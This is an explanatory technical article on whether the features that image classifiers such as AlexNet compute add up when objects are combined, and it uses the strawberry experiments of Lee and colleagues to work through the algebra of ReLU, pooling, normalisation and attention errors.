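# Feature arithmetic in deep image representations: do sums of features correspond to sums of image content?

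## Adding and subtracting image features: the idea and the terms

Feature arithmetic means adding or subtracting the numbers that an image-recognition neural network computes for different images, and asking whether the result corresponds to an image with the matching objects added or removed. Researchers use it to study how these networks represent scenes with several objects.

One picture shows two strawberries near the top of a white background, and another shows one strawberry at the bottom right of a white background. A network trained to classify photographs turns each picture into a list of a few thousand numbers. If we add the two lists entry by entry, does the sum represent a picture with all three strawberries in their original places? Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, tested sums of this kind on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They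 used a second network to turn the sums back into pictures, and for the earlier layers they tried, three strawberries appeared in the expected places.

### From an image to a feature vector

AlexNet is a convolutional network introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, across the image in steps of 4 pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image contains a certain pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a blob of some colour. Four more convolutional layers apply filters to the maps of the layer below. Three of the five layers are followed by a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each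 3-by-3 window. This shrinks the grid and discards that value's exact position in the window. After the last pooling step, 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells remain. Position is still easy to read from these maps, since a high value in the top left cell comes mostly from the upper left of the image.

The next three layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected and have no grid. Each of the 4,096 units in fc6 takes a weighted sum of all 9,216 values in the maps below it. The 4,096 units of fc7 do the same with the outputs of fc6, and fc8 has 1,000 units, one for each class of photograph that AlexNet distinguishes. Because a unit in fc6 has a separate weight for every cell of every map, these sums don't necessarily remove information about where a strawberry is, although training might. Lee and colleagues chose these layers on the common assumption that they depend less on an object's location than feature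 maps do, which therefore needs checking.

A unit's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit then passes this value through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, u), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Pre-activations of −0.1 and −8 both become 0, so the ReLU erases the difference between them. Lee and colleagues took their features before the ReLU to keep that information.

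The feature vector of an image x, written f(x), is the list of activations in one chosen layer. An operand is an image whose feature vector is used in a sum or difference. The target image is the result of adding or removing objects in the picture itself, which for strawberries on white paper can be done by cutting and pasting.

### The question as a test

For two images A and B with the same background, the question is whether f(A) + f(B) matches f(A and B together). Each operand also brings along the features of the empty background, f(blank), so the plain sum contains this baseline twice and one copy has to come off. With that correction, additivity is the property

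f(A) + f(B) − f(blank) = f(A and B together).

Subtraction uses the same equation in reverse. A network with non-linear layers need not satisfy the equation exactly, so the questions are how close it comes and how to measure that closeness.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses it to compare the vector for a composite scene with the sum of the vectors for its object and its background. Across 300,000 composites, the paper reports high additivity for CLIP and SigLIP2, two models trained on images together with text.

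High cosines can be misleading, though. The measure ignores length, so f(A) + f(A) has a cosine of exactly 1 with f(A). Values near 1 are also easy to reach in some layers. Lee and colleagues pasted 200 cut-out objects onto a white background, moved each one across the whole frame, and compared every resulting feature vector with the one for the same object in the top left corner. In fc7 the average cosine for the larger cut-outs was 0.949, so a sum of features with a cosine of 0.95 to its target in that layer would match it no better than a picture with the object in the wrong place.

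A fairer test is whether the sum lies nearer to the target's features than to those of plausible wrong images. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) applies this test to 625 generated product photographs, each showing two objects with patterned surfaces, such as a mug next to a vase. The paper represents each scene as a sum of object vectors and checks whether that sum identifies the correct scene, either among all 625 or among a set of four that includes the same concepts in a different combination. The results are well above chance, and the paper cites them as evidence that additive structure extends "to some degree" to more natural scenes.

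Lee and colleagues took another route and looked at the sum through a decoder. A decoder is any procedure that turns a feature vector back into an image, and it helps to know what such a procedure aims at. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained networks to predict images from their features with the smallest possible squared error. The best answer under that rule is the expected pre-image,

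D(v) = E[x | f(x) = v],

the average of all natural images that could have produced the vector v, weighted by how probable they are. If a layer's features leave the exact outline of an object open, the average over the possible outlines is blurred, and so the blur shows what the features fail to fix.

This definition assumes that some image has the vector v, which may be false when v is the sum of two feature vectors. In that case there are no images to average, and the decoder extrapolates from the vectors it was trained on. One safeguard, a re-encoding check, is to pass the decoded image through the classifier again and compare its features with the vector given to the decoder. If the two differ greatly, the image does not represent the vector, however convincing it looks.

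### Three claims in one picture

A decoded picture of three strawberries in the right places could suggest that the features add, that one can decode a recognisable image from the sum, and that the features record where objects are. Any one of these claims can hold for a network while another fails. Lee and colleagues used the strawberry experiment to argue about location. They reasoned that if the features encode position well, the decoded result should resemble the same arithmetic done on pixels, and they counted a good match as evidence against shift invariance, the property that moving an object leaves the feature vector unchanged.

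A real network shows that features can add while ignoring position. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier, BagNet, that looks at small square patches of the image one at a time, gives each patch a score for every class, and averages the scores over the image. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so scrambling the parts of an image while keeping their number constant leaves the decision as it was. Yet the scores add. Write ℓ for the class scores and q for the width of a patch in pixels. For two objects placed on a blank page more than q pixels apart, Brendel and Bethge's equation for separate changes to an image rearranges to

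ℓ(A and B together) = ℓ(A) + ℓ(B) − ℓ(blank),

which is additivity with the baseline taken off. BagNet is also a competent classifier. With patches of only 17 by 17 pixels it matches AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, where the correct class is among its first five guesses 80.5% of the time. So a network as good as AlexNet at AlexNet's own task could pass a numerical test of additivity on its class scores and carry no information about layout.

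Conversely, a unit can record the position of a single object perfectly even though its outputs do not add. Suppose a unit outputs the horizontal position, in pixels, of the centre of everything red in the image, and 0 for a blank page. A strawberry at 50 gives 50 and one at 170 gives 170. An image with both gives 110, the midpoint, while the separate outputs sum to 220.

A decoder also supplies much of the image content itself, so a plausible decoded image does not show that features are additive. Dosovitskiy and Brox gave their AlexNet decoders vectors that belonged to no image, drawing each entry separately from the values that unit had taken over 4,096 photographs. For the fully connected layers, the decoded images still looked somewhat natural. The researchers also decoded HOG features, a hand-designed description of edges, which they computed from greyscale images. The decoder often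 gave grass, trees and sky their correct colours, which it must have learned in training because the features contained no colour.

Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the decoded image hardly changed when they set all the non-zero values in an fc6 vector to one fixed number. Additivity is a claim about those values, so the result shows how a sum could be numerically far from the features of three strawberries and still decode to three strawberries. It does not transfer directly to the work of Lee and colleagues, who used a different decoder and took their features before the ReLU. The opposite case, where features add exactly but cannot be decoded, is simpler to construct. A single unit that measures how much darker an image is than a blank page, summed over all pixels, adds exactly for objects that do not overlap, but no decoder could recover a strawberry from it.

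Features can encode the positions of objects even when a decoded picture puts those objects in the wrong places. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and rough positions of objects from AlexNet's higher layers, even from fc8, so the features must have contained this information. An earlier method by Mahendran and Vedaldi, which searches for an image with matching features, gave sharper pictures from the same layers but lost colour and position entirely.

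### Word vectors and image generators

Arithmetic on learned representations comes from work on language. A word vector is a list of numbers that a model learns for a word from large amounts of text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) recounts the example that made this arithmetic famous. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose closest word vector is that of "queen". The paper also introduces models designed to preserve such regularities. Researchers later disputed how much these analogies reveal about the vectors. The corrected sum for image features, f(A) + f(B) − f(blank), has the same form. Because it adds two vectors and subtracts one, it counts anything that all three share once, whereas the plain sum f(A) + f(B) counts it twice.

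Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied this idea to images. They trained a generator, a network that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 by 64 pixel image, against a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones. The space of possible inputs is the generator's latent space. Arithmetic on the inputs for single images gave unstable results, but when they first averaged the inputs of three examples of each visual concept, the generator consistently produced images that matched the intended combination. The same arithmetic on pixels gave a noisy overlap, because faces in different images do not line up. They also built a "turn" vector from averaged samples of faces looking left and faces looking right, and adding it to other samples could rotate those faces.

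Pixel arithmetic works for images of strawberries on a white page if one copy of the white is subtracted. The target image therefore exists, and anyone can compute its features and compare them with the result of the feature arithmetic. This makes strawberries a better test than faces in one respect, because viewers can judge a generated face only by their impression that it is the right sort of face.

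Success with feature arithmetic in a generator's latent space is weak evidence that it will work in a classifier. A generator maps numbers to images and is trained to turn every input drawn from its latent space into a convincing picture. Radford and colleagues moved step by step between random points in that space and got a plausible bedroom at each step. A sum of latent vectors can go back into the generator if it stays within the range of inputs used in training. A classifier maps images to features and is trained only to produce correct labels, so it may discard whatever the labels do not require. Nothing in this training ensures that the sum of two feature vectors is the feature vector of any image. Lee and colleagues make this point about AlexNet, and find it impressive that one can recover even an unaltered image from its fully connected layers.

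Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's, so that the whole system learned to reproduce images, and the reconstructions from the higher layers became much better. They treat this improvement as an estimate of the image information that AlexNet loses when it is trained to predict labels. A decoder for the ordinary AlexNet has to make up for that loss with what it has learned about natural images in general.

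## When a network's features must add, and when they cannot

Whether a layer satisfies the additivity equation depends on the arithmetic it performs. Some layers satisfy it exactly, whatever their trained weights are, while others satisfy it only under special conditions. Algebra below that has no cited source follows directly from the definitions of the layers and is not a published result.

### Affine layers and the baseline

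A layer is affine if it computes h(x) = Wx + b, where W is a table of fixed weights and b is a list of constants called biases. Convolutional and fully connected layers both have this form before their ReLU. Let x be the image measured from the background, so that a blank page is 0 and a strawberry is the list of changes it makes to the pixels. If objects A and B do not overlap, the picture with both is x_A + x_B, and

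h(A) + h(B) − h(blank) = (Wx_A + b) + (Wx_B + b) − b = W(x_A + x_B) + b = h(A and B together).

According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, AlexNet's input is the image minus the average of the training images, so a white page enters the network as positive numbers rather than zeros. An affine layer still satisfies f(A and B together) = f(A) + f(B) − f(blank), because the picture with both objects equals A + B − blank in raw pixels, and an affine layer preserves any combination whose coefficients add up to 1. Each picture's features include the baseline f(blank), so the plain sum f(A) + f(B) counts it twice, while the difference f(A and B together) − f(B) cancels it. That difference represents the change that A makes to a picture, and adding f(blank) to it gives the features of a picture of A.

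A unit with two inputs is enough to check this. Let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), with weights (2, 3) and bias 1. The unit's value is 1 for the blank page, 3 for A, 4 for B and 6 for A and B together. The plain sum of the values for A and B is 7, and the corrected sum, which subtracts the baseline of 1, matches the actual value of 6. Subtracting the value for B from the value for A and B together gives 2, which is 1 less than the value for A alone because the subtraction also removes the baseline.

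In AlexNet, the biases of fc6 and fc7 started at 1, so when training began these layers had a non-zero baseline even for an input of zeros. Lee and colleagues describe adding and subtracting feature vectors with no baseline term. Leaving out the features of a blank white page may be one reason why the background of a decoded subtraction was noisy.

### What a ReLU does to a sum

The table gives the values for both units when the weights change to (2, −3) and the bias stays at 1. The last row shows the corrected sum.

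| Image | Weights (2, 3) | Weights (2, −3), before ReLU | Weights (2, −3), after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| A and B together | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected sum | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The corrected sum for the new unit is right before the ReLU, where it is 0, but wrong after it, where it is 2. Object B lowers the unit's value by 3, but the ReLU cuts the result off at 0, so most of that reduction is missing from B's own feature. In the joint picture, A has raised the unit's value, so the full reduction takes effect.

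If objects A and B change the pre-activation by a and b, the error in the corrected sum is at most the smaller of |a| and |b|. Adding B changes the ReLU's output by something between 0 and b, whether or not A is in the picture. The error is the difference between the change with A and the change without it, so it cannot be larger than |b|. By the same reasoning, it cannot be larger than |a|. In the example, a is 2 and b is −3, so the error of 2 is as large as it can be. The corrected sum is either right or too low when a and b have the same sign, and either right or too high when they have opposite signs.

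A ReLU preserves additivity in two common situations. The first is when the pre-activation has the same sign for all four images (blank, A, B and both), so the ReLU either passes all four values unchanged or outputs 0 for all of them. The second is when one object has no effect on the unit.

The first situation extends to whole networks. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the derivative of a ReLU as a switch that is 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. If a network contains only affine layers and ReLUs, all images with the same switch settings pass through the same affine map, so the features of four such images would add exactly in every layer. But AlexNet has 650,000 units, and a strawberry that changed no switches would hardly change the features. Any exact additivity in AlexNet's convolutional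 layers must therefore come mostly from units that one of the objects does not reach.

### AlexNet's convolutional layers

A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect its value. If that region contains A and no part of B, adding B does not change the unit's value, so f(A and B together) = f(A) and f(B) = f(blank). The corrected sum is then exact, however non-linear the steps below the unit are. Additivity can therefore fail only in units whose receptive fields include parts of both objects. BagNet's version of the equation requires changes to lie more than one patch width apart for the same reason.

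Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the width of this region. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all the layers below it. A layer's stride is the step by which its filter moves. They report a width of 195 pixels for AlexNet's last pooled map. The smaller widths in the table come from applying their formula one layer at a time.

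| Stage of AlexNet | Receptive field | New source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 px | ReLU, then response normalisation |
| Pooling 1 | 19 px | Maximum |
| Convolution 2 | 51 px | ReLU, then response normalisation |
| Pooling 2 | 67 px | Maximum |
| Convolution 3 | 99 px | ReLU |
| Convolution 4 | 131 px | ReLU |
| Convolution 5 | 163 px | ReLU |
| Pooling 5 | 195 px | Maximum |
| fc6, before its ReLU | Whole image | None |
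| fc7, before its ReLU | Whole image | ReLU of fc6 |
| fc8 | Whole image | ReLU of fc7 |

Max pooling breaks additivity differently from a ReLU, because it keeps only the largest response in each window. Suppose a 3-by-3 window contains a response of 5 to A at one position, a response of 3 to B at another, and only zeros for a blank page. The pooled value is 5 for A, 3 for B and 5 for both together, while the corrected sum is 8.

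Local response normalisation makes strong activations in neighbouring maps suppress each other. It divides an activation by (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75, where S is the sum of the squared activations at the same position in up to five adjacent maps, including its own. When activations are small, the divisor hardly varies, so the step is close to a plain rescaling. But large activations are compressed. If the adjacent maps are zero at that position, an activation of 100 becomes about 44 and one of 200 only about 52. Normalisation therefore makes a unit's response to one object depend on the other object wherever both already have an effect, though it does not widen the receptive field, because it works at a single position.

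The number of units two strawberries share depends on where they are on the page. Suppose the page is 224 pixels wide and high, with one strawberry of 50 by 50 pixels placed 24 pixels from the top and left edges, and a second placed 24 pixels from the bottom and right edges. Neighbouring cells of the last pooled map have receptive fields 32 pixels apart. Tracing each cell back to the page shows that 16 of the 36 cells in every map reach both strawberries. The other 20 add exactly. If the strawberries lie side by side in the middle of the page, all 36 cells reach both, so locality doesn't guarantee that any of them add.

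### Why shared units may still nearly add

Pixels near the edge of a unit's receptive field usually have little influence on the unit's value. Luo and colleagues measure this influence by the partial derivative of the value with respect to the pixel, and they call the region of non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Their simplest case is a stack of convolutional layers with no ReLUs and every weight equal to 1, where the derivative equals the number of paths from the pixel to the unit. With four layers of 2-by-2 filters, the receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels. The path counts along one dimension are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so in two dimensions the central pixel has 36 paths to the unit and each corner pixel has one.

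As the number of layers n grows, these counts approach a Gaussian curve whose width grows with √n. The full receptive field grows in proportion to n, so the effective part shrinks relative to it as 1/√n. Luo and colleagues extend the result to random weights, and also to ReLUs under the simplifying assumption that the switches are independent of the weights. They also measured trained networks. In one that labels street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, and the effective one grew during training from about 100 pixels across to almost 150.

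An object at the edge of a unit's receptive field changes the unit's pre-activation only slightly, so it can cause only a small ReLU error in that unit. Features may therefore add approximately even when most units have both objects in their receptive fields.

The argument is at best suggestive for strawberries in AlexNet. A derivative describes a tiny change to a pixel, whereas adding a strawberry to a white page is a large change that can turn many units on or off. AlexNet also has only five convolutional layers, so the effective part of its receptive field has had little room to shrink relative to the whole, and Luo and colleagues did not measure it for AlexNet.

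### From fc6 to fc8

Write p(x) for the last pooled maps, and define the additivity error of a layer as

e = f(A) + f(B) − f(blank) − f(A and B together).

Before its ReLU, fc6 is Wp(x) + b. The four copies of the bias cancel, leaving e(fc6) = W e(p), so fc6 adds exactly whenever the pooled maps do. When they do not, the weights can enlarge or shrink the error, and errors from different cells can cancel. Dropout, which randomly sets half of the outputs of fc6 and fc7 to zero during training, does not change this, because the trained AlexNet uses all the units and multiplies their outputs by 0.5, which is an affine step.

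Locality stops helping at the ReLU of fc6. In the example with strawberries in opposite corners, 20 of the 36 pooled cells were safe from error because at most one strawberry reached them. But every fc6 unit draws on all the cells, so in general both strawberries affect every unit. The ReLU then introduces an error wherever the two effects carry a unit across zero in a way that the corrected sum does not reproduce. These errors carry through to the pre-activations of fc7 and then to fc8, where the errors from the ReLU of fc7 are added. Taking a layer's features before its ReLU, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids the error from that ReLU but not the errors from earlier layers.

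Feature arithmetic should therefore work less well in deeper layers, even if those layers lose no spatial information. This is not guaranteed, because trained weights could cancel part of the accumulated error. A small example shows that a layer can lose additivity without losing information. Suppose the layer contains the unit with weights (2, −3) and bias 1, along with its mirror image, which has weights (−2, 3) and bias −1. After the ReLU, the pair outputs (1, 0) for the blank page, (3, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (0, 0) for both. Subtracting the second number from the first always recovers the first unit's pre-activation, so the ReLU has destroyed no information. Yet the corrected sum is (2, 2), while the output for the joint picture is (0, 0).

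No image can have the features (2, 2), because the two units are never positive at the same time. A decoder that subtracts one unit from the other would still correctly decode this vector as 0. A decoder trained on the features of real images would have to extrapolate, as it would for any vector that no image produces.

Lee and colleagues found that the arithmetic worked less reliably in fc7 and fc8 than in fc6, and they took this as a sign that deeper layers encode less spatial information. Accumulated ReLU error would produce the same pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Decoding an unaltered image from each layer is a more useful comparison because it involves no sum, so errors from adding features can't explain any misplaced objects.

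### Weights for each location, and averages over all of them

fc6 has separate weights for each cell, so it can keep an object's position. Suppose one of the 256 pooled maps has the value 8 in the cell where a strawberry lies and 0 elsewhere. An fc6 unit with a weight of 1 for the top left cell of that map and −1 for the bottom right cell outputs 8 for a strawberry in the top left and −8 for one in the bottom right. With strawberries in both cells, it outputs 0, the sum of those two outputs.

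The fc6 layer must discard some information because it reduces 9,216 numbers to 4,096. At least 5,120 independent directions of change in the pooled maps leave every fc6 unit unchanged. We cannot tell from this count whether moving a strawberry changes the maps in a direction close to one of those. Training on random 224-pixel crops of 256-pixel images, and on their mirror images, encouraged AlexNet to give the same label to an object in slightly different places. But training scored only the output of fc8, so fc6 could keep the position as long as later layers ignored it.

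ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, has neither fc6 nor fc7. It averages each of its final maps over all positions (global average pooling) and feeds the averages into a single fully connected layer. For a 224-pixel image, these maps have 7 by 7 cells. A strawberry that produces a value of 8 in one of the 49 cells contributes 8/49 to the average wherever that cell is, and two such strawberries contribute 16/49. As with BagNet's averaged scores, the values add exactly but do not record the layout. The additivity error of the average is the average of the cells' errors, so it is never larger than the largest of them, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. The fully connected layer is affine and adds no new error before the class scores.

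Local response normalisation is one source of error in AlexNet. Batch normalisation has since superseded it, as Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* notes. After training, batch normalisation is affine because it rescales and shifts each map by constants that are the same for every image.

The final maps of ResNet-50 are less promising. Araujo and colleagues calculate a receptive field of 483 pixels for them, so each of the 49 cells covers the whole of a 224-pixel page. No cell's location guarantees that its features will add, and each cell's value depends on dozens of earlier ReLUs. Only the weak influence of distant pixels can keep the errors small. Such wide receptive fields also weaken the conclusion about position. Averaging discards the order of the cells, but some maps could respond more strongly throughout when a strawberry is on the left, and an average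 would preserve that difference. Lee and colleagues could still tell left from right using ResNet-50's output features.

### Normalisation and attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, adds a fixed vector for the patch's position, and passes the tokens through a series of attention layers, where they influence each other. The position vectors are part of the baseline and drop out with it. The map from patches to tokens is affine, but the attention layers are not.

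Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike the constants in batch normalisation, both numbers depend on the image. For example, suppose a two-entry token is (1, 0) for the blank page, A adds (2, 0) and B adds (0, 2). The token is then (3, 0) for A, (1, 2) for B and (3, 2) for both. Normalisation turns these into (1, −1) for the blank page, (1, −1) for A, (−1, 1) for B and (1, −1) for both. The corrected sum, A plus B minus the blank page, is (−1, 1), which is the negative of the actual value for both. This is an extreme case, because normalising two entries preserves only their order. In a token with hundreds of entries, the standard deviation may hardly differ between the four images, and the step is then close to affine.

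Attention replaces a token's information with a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens, because the softmax function makes the weights positive and forces them to add up to 1. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, use this to prove that transformers cannot represent additive functions of a sequence, apart from trivial ones that are constant or depend on the first token alone. They compare a sequence that contains a single word with one that repeats the word. An additive function gives the two sequences different scores if the word contributes anything to the score. A transformer's output is the same for both, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector however many there are.

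The proof leaves out position vectors, but Leemann and colleagues also tested ordinary language models that have them. They generated sequences from ten words with fixed scores and labelled each sequence at random, with odds set by the sum of its words' scores. Transformers trained on these labels gave almost constant outputs as a positive word was repeated more times, regardless of how many layers they had. Two-layer ReLU networks learned the sum well. So although a ReLU can break additivity, a network that uses ReLUs can still learn an additive relation when the training data contain one.

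The theorem does not transfer directly to pictures, because it concerns sequences of different lengths. Adding a strawberry to a page replaces a blank patch with a strawberry patch and leaves the number of patches the same. If the attention weights were fixed, the average would be an affine function of the patches and would satisfy the corrected equation exactly, but the weights depend on the content. Leemann and colleagues propose a simple model of this dependence, in which each token has a value and an importance, and the output is the importance-weighted average of the values.

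We can apply that model to a page of four patches, where a strawberry patch has value 1 and a blank patch has value 0. If all patches have equal weight, one strawberry gives 1/4 and two give 1/2, so the sum is right. If a strawberry patch has nine times the weight of a blank one, one strawberry gives 9/12, or 0.75, and two give 18/20, or 0.9. The corrected sum of two one-strawberry outputs is 1.5, which is too high. As the weight of strawberry patches grows further, the output approaches 1 for both one strawberry and two, so it shows that strawberries are present but not how many there are.

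However, each block adds its result to the tokens it received, so the affine part of the original patch vectors can bypass attention. It reaches later layers alongside the attention averages and continues to add exactly until a later normalisation rescales it.

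## Adding and removing objects in AlexNet's features

AlexNet's structure does not guarantee that the features of two large objects will add in its fully connected layers, so only an experiment can show whether they do. Lee and colleagues tested this with hand-made pictures. They describe the arithmetic as a side product of their study, which mostly measures how features change when an object moves across the image.

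### How the experiment worked

The researchers pasted cut-out objects onto a white page, placing them so that the same arithmetic on the pixels has an obvious answer. Their paper shows one subtraction and one addition, both with strawberries. In the subtraction, the first image has two strawberries at the top and one in the lower left corner, and the second has only the top two, so the target is a single strawberry in the lower left. In the addition, one image has two strawberries at the top and the other has one at the bottom right, so the target has all three.

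For each of fc6, fc7 and fc8, they recorded the pre-activations for both operands, added or subtracted the two vectors, and decoded the result as well as each operand on its own. The decoder was DeePSiM, a network that Dosovitskiy and Brox published in 2016 for turning AlexNet's features into sharp, natural-looking images. DeePSiM had versions for only these three layers, so the experiment left out the convolutional layers.

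The published DeePSiM decodes features taken after the ReLU, which are never negative, so its training didn't include the negative values that subtraction produces. Lee and Wagstaff (2019) had the same problem decoding differences between feature vectors in *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, so they retrained DeePSiM on values from before the ReLU. Lee and colleagues reused these retrained weights. The new training data included negative values, but only in the features of real images, not in sums or differences of features.

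Lee and Wagstaff trained the decoder on features from CaffeNet, which has the same arrangement of layers as AlexNet. The strawberry features presumably came from CaffeNet too, although the strawberry paper calls the network AlexNet. Unit 17 of one trained network has no particular relation to unit 17 of another, so a decoder trained on CaffeNet would produce nonsense from the features of a separately trained AlexNet. The paper's similarity measurements, however, come from a different network, the standard AlexNet supplied with PyTorch.

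### Results for the three layers

| Layer | Operands on their own | Subtraction | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| fc6 | No errors reported | Strawberry in the lower left, as expected, on a noisy background | Matches the target |
| fc7 | No errors reported | Extra strawberry in the bottom right | Matches the target |
| fc8 | Three strawberries decoded as four or more in the subtraction; first operand correct in the addition | Extra strawberry in the bottom right | Top left strawberry missing |

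Neither image used in the subtraction had a strawberry in the bottom right corner, so the extra one at fc7 and fc8 is not left over from an incomplete removal.

Lee and colleagues repeated the arithmetic with other objects and combinations of operands. They report that the decoded results for fc6 consistently matched the pixel arithmetic, whereas those for fc7 and fc8 were "less consistent or completely inaccurate". The paper's descriptions of fc7 are inconsistent. An early figure presents an fc7 addition as evidence that the features preserve "almost complete spatial information", and the conclusion lists fc7 with fc6 as a layer where the arithmetic works, but the results section groups it with fc8. The two published examples fit either description, because the fc7 result was correct for the addition but not for the subtraction.

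### What the pictures show about position

The authors conclude that the fully connected layers contain spatial information, and this conclusion is well supported. A decoder can learn from its training images what a strawberry looks like, but not where these particular strawberries belong. If three of them appear in the right places, their positions must have been in the vector. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that the features ignore position, so it hardly matters here that the authors picked their examples.

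They did not need sums to reach this conclusion, though. The individual feature vectors at fc6 and fc7 apparently decoded correctly before any arithmetic, and Dosovitskiy and Brox had already concluded from unaltered photographs that AlexNet's higher layers depend on colour and pose more than one might expect. The sums could provide evidence about additivity, which the paper does not discuss as a separate question.

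The claim that deeper layers contain less spatial information is harder to defend. Its best support is the fc8 operand with three strawberries, which the decoder reconstructed as four or more. This reconstruction involved no feature arithmetic, so arithmetic can't explain the error. But fc8 may have lost the layout, or the decoder may have failed to recover a layout that fc8 kept. Lee and Wagstaff also found fc8 the hardest of the three layers to decode, which they expected because it is the furthest from the convolutional layers.

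The other failures provide less evidence about position. In the fc8 addition, the decoder drew the first operand correctly, so that operand's vector contained information about the top left strawberry. The strawberry disappeared only when Lee and colleagues added the second vector, so a loss of information in fc8 cannot explain the failure on its own. The fc7 results raise a similar difficulty, because a layer contains the same spatial information whether one adds or subtracts its vectors. Accuracy also declined only slightly with depth in the paper's own classifier test. For the larger cut-outs, a simple classifier correctly identified whether an object was on the left or the right in 99.9% of cases from fc6 and 98.4% from fc8.

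The position of the extra strawberry does fit the authors' interpretation. It appeared at roughly the mirror image of the real one's position, and their similarity measurements show that AlexNet's features change less when an object moves sideways than when it moves up or down. If a feature vector is about equally compatible with a strawberry on either side, a decoder trained to minimise squared error would tend to draw a faint one in both places. DeePSiM's training rewards sharp images, so it might draw two solid ones instead. This is only a guess, because only one subtraction has been published.

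### The missing blank page

Lee and colleagues describe no correction for the baseline, which may account for the noisy background after the subtraction at fc6. Let b be the features of the blank page and s the change that one strawberry makes to them. Even if such changes add perfectly, the subtraction gives s instead of b + s, and the addition gives 2b plus three changes instead of b plus three changes. Both results are off by exactly one b, but the two errors have different effects.

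The paper's similarity measurements allow a rough estimate of the damage. (The estimate is simple algebra and not a published result.) Let c be the cosine between the features of two pictures that show the same object in different places. If b and the changes are all perpendicular to each other, and the changes all have the same length |s|, then

c = |b|² / (|b|² + |s|²),

and the cosine between the uncorrected difference and its target is √(1 − c). A similar calculation gives the cosine for the uncorrected sum. The table uses the average values of c that the paper reports for larger cut-outs, compared with the same object in the top left corner.

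| Layer | Measured c | Uncorrected difference and its target | Uncorrected sum and its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| fc6 | 0.830 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| fc7 | 0.949 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| fc8 | 0.918 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

Even in a perfectly additive network, then, omitting the baseline would barely affect addition but would badly harm subtraction, more so in fc7 and fc8 than in fc6. This fits the published results, in which subtraction worked best at fc6 and addition succeeded at fc6 and fc7. The failed addition at fc8 must have another cause, such as errors from earlier ReLUs or the decoder's general weakness at that layer.

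The table probably exaggerates the effect, because two pictures of the same object in different places share the object's identity as well as the white page, and the calculation attributes everything they share to the white page. The measurements also come from PyTorch's AlexNet and from objects such as cars, dogs and bananas, but no strawberries.

Lee and Wagstaff found that the retrained decoder sometimes returned blank or uninterpretable images when given feature differences from fc6 and fc8. They attributed this to the values in a difference vector, which can fall in a very different range from the feature values of natural images. For fc6, they solved the problem by adding the same constant to every entry, which brought the vector's average back to a normal level. This kind of shift did not fully solve the problem for fc8. Adding b would be a more precise correction, since it restores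 each unit's own baseline.

Lee and Wagstaff's results at fc7 fit the estimate less well. They successfully decoded differences at fc7 without any shift, although fc7 is the worst of the three layers in the table. However, they wanted a picture that a person could interpret, which is possible even if a strawberry is in the wrong corner.

Jake Lee is the first author of both papers, so he knew about the shift when he worked on the strawberries and could have used it at fc6 without mentioning it. If he did, fc6 had an advantage in the subtraction that the other layers lacked. The authors published code for reproducing their experiments, which is the place to start checking whether the shift was used.

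### Can the order of the layers decide between the explanations?

A loss of spatial information and a build-up of ReLU errors would both make the results worse from fc6 to fc8, so the order of the results is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

The good results at fc6 are more informative, because the structure of the network does not guarantee them. An interactive page by Lee, Yang and Wang, in *Shift Invariance Experiments*, uses a strawberry cut-out of 100 by 100 pixels on a white page of 224 by 224. The paper does not give the size of the strawberries in the arithmetic, but if it was the same, the receptive fields of all 36 cells in the last pooled maps would overlap every strawberry, wherever it lay. No cell would then avoid additivity errors just because an object was outside its receptive field. If fc6 still gave the right picture, either the errors were small or the decoder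 was robust to them.

The decoded pictures cannot separate those two possibilities, but decoding a few extra vectors could. The most useful would be the features of the target image itself. Lee and colleagues describe decoding the operands and the results, but they show the target only as a picture made from pixels. One test would be to extract the fc7 features of the picture with a single strawberry in the lower left and decode them. This vector involves no subtraction, so the layer or the decoder would be at fault if the extra strawberry appeared again, and the subtraction would be at fault if it did not.

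In the second case, the next step would be to add the features of a blank page to the difference. If that removed the extra strawberry, the missing baseline was the cause. If the strawberry stayed, the remaining possible causes would be the errors from earlier ReLUs, which one could measure directly as the distance between the corrected difference and the target's features. These tests require only the original network, the same decoder and a few more images.

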